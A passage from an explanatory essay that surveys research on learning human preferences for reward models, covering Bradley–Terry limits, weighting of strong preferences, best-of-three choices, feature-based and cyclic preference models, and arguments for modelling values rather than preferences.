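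Their own remedy is for the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. The training data did not show which criterion people had used. An ordinary reward model trained on these choices preferred a harmful response to a safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model with ranges did so for 32%, but for only 13% when the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The ranges widen when choices conflict, so inferred answers that agree with direct ones would not widen them.

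*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains the same problem in terms of weights. Under simplifying assumptions, the standard fit weights each person's utilities by the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose a given side, averaged over the pairs they might see. Someone who chooses one side 73% of the time gets a weight of about 0.2, and someone who chooses it 99% of the time gets about 0.01. People with strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in a simple average.

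Their method searches for scores that put the majority's choice on top in as many comparisons as possible, without trying to match the exact percentages. The resulting scores rank outcomes by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that for each person who likes an outcome 3 points more than average, another likes it 3 points less.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 people simulated by a language model using real people's survey answers. The angle between the estimated and true average utilities, which would be 0° for a perfect estimate, fell from 63° to 41°. Disagreement with the average person's preferences fell from 12% to 8%. Both measures improved even though the simulated people did not meet the symmetry condition.

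The method can still fail when preference strengths are severely asymmetric, as the paper's introductory example shows. Suppose 70% of people prefer option 1 by 1 point, and 30% prefer option 2 by 100 points. Option 2 is far better on average. But the first group chooses option 1 about 73% of the time, which gives option 1 a narrow majority of 51% (0.7 × 0.73). The standard fit gets this wrong, and so does the new method, because it follows the majority.

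Both remedies treat the choices as preferences and try to combine them better. Ghafouri and colleagues object that some of the choices may not be preferences. An even split between two responses could mean that people are indifferent, that they form two camps, or that they are guessing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset about harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The results therefore depend on whose answers count, but the remaining answers weren't necessarily better, since inferred answers can be consistent too.

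### Choosing the best of three

In the standard Bradley–Terry model, knowing that a person likes one option doesn't help predict whether they will like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the utilities of different options can be correlated across people. They prove that a learner can't recover these correlations from any number of pairwise choices, but can recover them from choices of the best of three options.

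A simple case shows why. Suppose that the sea, a lake and a city are equally popular on average, so each wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. In one population, people's opinions of the three are unrelated. In another, people who love the sea nearly always love lakes just as much:

| | Unrelated tastes | Sea and lake go together |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Sea is best of three | 33% | 25% |
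| Lake is best of three | 33% | 25% |
| City is best of three | 33% | 50% |

In the second population, the sea and the lake split the votes of people who like water. Both populations make the same pairwise choices, so those choices can't show which population made them.

In simulations where correlations were the only thing to learn, a model trained on pairs predicted people's other choices correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained on best-of-three choices reached 79%. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the gain over the ordinary model modest. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the ordinary model chose two cuts of tuna, while the correlated model chose tuna and sea urchin, because people who dislike one tend to like the other.

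Adding a third option might also help separate quick reactions from considered ones. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) is a theoretical study of people whose choices always reflect two systems at once, one of them deliberate. It shows that pairwise choices can't isolate the deliberate ranking, but a learner can recover it by adding a third option and measuring how the relative chances of choosing the first two change. Ranking options by how often people choose them can even give the exact reverse of the deliberate ranking. These results depend on people choosing as the model describes. A deliberate ranking also need not be composite in Armstrong's sense, because a person can think slowly about a single comparison.

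Asking people to rank three options at once has a drawback for Armstrong's purposes. If Ruth ranks the sea first, the mountains second and home third, she has also ranked the sea above home, though she may not have compared them directly and had no chance to contradict herself. If she were asked about each pair separately, she could prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the sea. Those answers could reveal that her direct judgement of the sea and home disagrees with the ranking implied by the other two.

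### Scoring features separately

Instead of learning one overall score directly, a reward model can score several features of a response and combine them. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used 13 features, including whether a response is factual, easy to understand, repetitive or too long. A language model scores each response on each feature. A statistical fit then finds the weights λ that best predict which response people chose:

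P(A over B) = σ(λ₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + λ₁₃(a₁₃ − b₁₃)),

where a₁ and b₁ are the scores of A and B on the first feature, and so on.

Go and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and had each reward model pick the best. Another language model then compared that pick with a random response from the same set. The standard reward model's pick won 59% of the time. A reward model that scored features using the same underlying language model as the standard one won 74%, and one that used the stronger GPT-3.5 won 81%. On a second dataset, the first two were almost level, at 56% and 58%. Because a language model judged the responses, these results are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

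Choosing the features by hand takes work and may leave something out. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features automatically. It performed about as well as the hand-picked set with the same number of features, and better with more.

Rubric-based rewards are a related approach. A language model checks a response against a written list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect, and the developer combines the results into one reward. The criteria can differ from task to task, which allows more detail than a fixed set of features. But if the points for each criterion are fixed in advance, overlapping criteria can count the same merit twice, as Armstrong may have done with the admirers of the relic. Fitting the weights to people's choices can offset this double counting by reducing the weights of overlapping features.

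These models can represent one kind of composite answer, the kind reached by weighing features. A developer can correct one term and leave the others alone, as with the parts of Armstrong's verdict on the relic. But the weights are learned from final choices, and a fire chief following a single rule might make the same choices, so the weights don't show that anyone weighed these features. The total is still a Bradley–Terry score, so a chain of comparisons must agree with the direct comparison.

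### Allowing circles

A model can let the direct comparison disagree with the chain if it gives each response more than one number. In the model that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each response is a vector. In the simplest version, with two numbers per response, the log-odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If both vectors have length 1, this equals the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. Suppose the sea, the mountains and home are spaced 120° apart around a circle, anticlockwise in that order. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so people choose the sea over the mountains, the mountains over home, and home over the sea, each 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give all three the same utility and predict 50% for every pair.

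The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's second number is 1, so the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, an ordinary difference in utility. Zhang and colleagues report that their model was nearly perfectly accurate on data they built to contain circles, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also beat the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

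With two numbers per response, though, no fourth holiday could beat the three on the circle, because it would always lose to at least one of them. Longer vectors help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proved that for any fixed length, some circle leaves no room for an option that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary utility to the circular part:

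log-odds of A over B = (U(A) − U(B)) + circular part.

An option with a high enough utility then beats everything on the circle. This raised one small model's score on a newer version of RewardBench by 1.23%, so allowing for circles seems to matter much less there than on data designed to contain them.

When someone's preferences form a circle, least squares treats the conflict as error. A model with a circular part keeps the conflict, so it could represent a person who accepts every step towards a world of trillions but rejects that world. But it doesn't record which answers the person inferred, and these can hide a circle. If Ruth would choose home over the sea in a direct comparison, but answers "the sea" because it follows from her other two preferences, the model will learn an ordinary ranking.

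Pooled data can also contain circular preferences that nobody holds at any one time. The adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on where she was teaching had a transitive ranking every day, but her majority choices across days were circular. The same can happen in a group if each person's ranking is transitive but the rankings differ. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of consistent rankings can explain circular choices by language models, but whether it also explains annotators' circular choices is a separate question.

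Some developers prefer to remove circles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to choices that are noisy and partly circular. When recorded choices form a circle that contradicts a reward model checked against verified human data, the developers correct those choices or give them less weight. This should remove many slips. It could also remove a considered judgement that conflicts with a chain, which is the answer that would be most useful for Armstrong's learner to check with the person.

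### Modelling how people choose

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, model how people choose. They assume people have stable utilities but can't know them exactly. In their model, a person choosing between hotels forms a rough impression of how good each one is overall, and also compares them feature by feature, noticing that one is cheaper or that two have about the same rating. Both kinds of information contain errors. The person combines them into a best estimate of each hotel's utility and picks the hotel with the highest estimate.

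The process model can explain some choices that a Bradley–Terry model can't. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third trip, to London without coffee, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. In a Bradley–Terry model, a new option can only take choices away from the others. In the process model, the new trip is useful evidence for people who are unsure of their utilities. London with coffee clearly beats it on one feature and ties on the rest, so they can reasonably raise their estimate of London with coffee.

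De Peuter and colleagues tested several models on choices about which of two voting districts had a more compact shape. They measured how well each model predicted new choices, then checked its inferred utilities against rankings that other participants had made. An agreement of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The context model in the table lets the weight of each feature depend on the options on offer:

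| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Context model | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Process model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Process and context combined | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The process model predicted choices less well than the context model, yet its utilities agreed with the rankings more than twice as closely. A developer who judged the models only by their predictions would have picked the wrong one. De Peuter and colleagues got this agreement only after adding assumptions about which errors people were likely to make, which fits Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that behaviour alone is not enough to infer preferences. People were judging the compactness of shapes, so the result may not carry over to values.

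*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an older model of this kind, which infers what people want while allowing for false beliefs and for plans that people abandon when the time comes to act. If Ruth booked the mountains because she wrongly thought they were dry, the model could attribute the booking to that belief rather than to a love of rain. In an experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also explained them by false beliefs or abandoned plans.

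Process models come closest to representing a composite answer, because they describe how several judgements produce one choice. De Peuter and colleagues' model covers weighing but not chaining, because people in it compare only the options in front of them. A developer could extend it so that people sometimes infer their answer from earlier ones. But pooled choices would not show how often people do this, because inferred and direct answers can produce the same 88%. The developer would need each person's earlier answers, and preferably an account of how they decided.

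### Whether to start from preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think AI researchers go wrong earlier, by treating preferences as basic when people construct them from values and reasons. "Ruth prefers the sea" leaves out whether she wants quiet, exercise or time with her sister, so a learner can't tell what she would think of a crowded beach, though it could make a good guess if it knew her reasons.

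Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or fairness. Next, the person tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides what to do. Under this model, almost every preference that involves more than one value is composite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people don't go through all the stages every time, because people can store the results of earlier stages. That would explain how a conclusion Ruth once reached by reasoning could become a quick reaction.

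One reply is that a utility function can include the reasons. It could take scores for helpfulness, honesty and so on as inputs, as in the feature models, and output the person's overall judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this idea but raise three objections. A utility function implies that people can always weigh their values against each other. It also doesn't justify the trade-offs it contains. And some values are hard to reduce to a score, since judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do.

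Their example of the first problem is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If someone were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher income in the second country would make them choose it. Many people would still be unable to decide. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this inability to decide, because it treats an even split as equal utility. A system that must recommend one country needs some way to choose, but it could also tell the person that their values don't settle the question.

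The third objection is now weaker in practice, because a language model can score helpfulness by reading the whole conversation. The second still applies. A weight of 0.3 on honesty can be used to predict a person's choices, but the model doesn't include the reason for that weight, so it would have nothing to revise if the reason turned out to be false.

This criticism applies less to Armstrong than to most developers of reward models. His partial preferences are much like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' separate evaluations, and his meta-preferences cover how to combine them. But he insists on ending with a complete utility function, whereas they would leave gaps. They would also give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, while he takes his evidence from first reactions.

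Their alternative is to align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as what makes a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. Measuring each person's preferences exactly would then matter less. The negotiators would still have to judge particular cases, and if they inferred some verdicts from earlier ones, counting every verdict would overstate the support for a standard.
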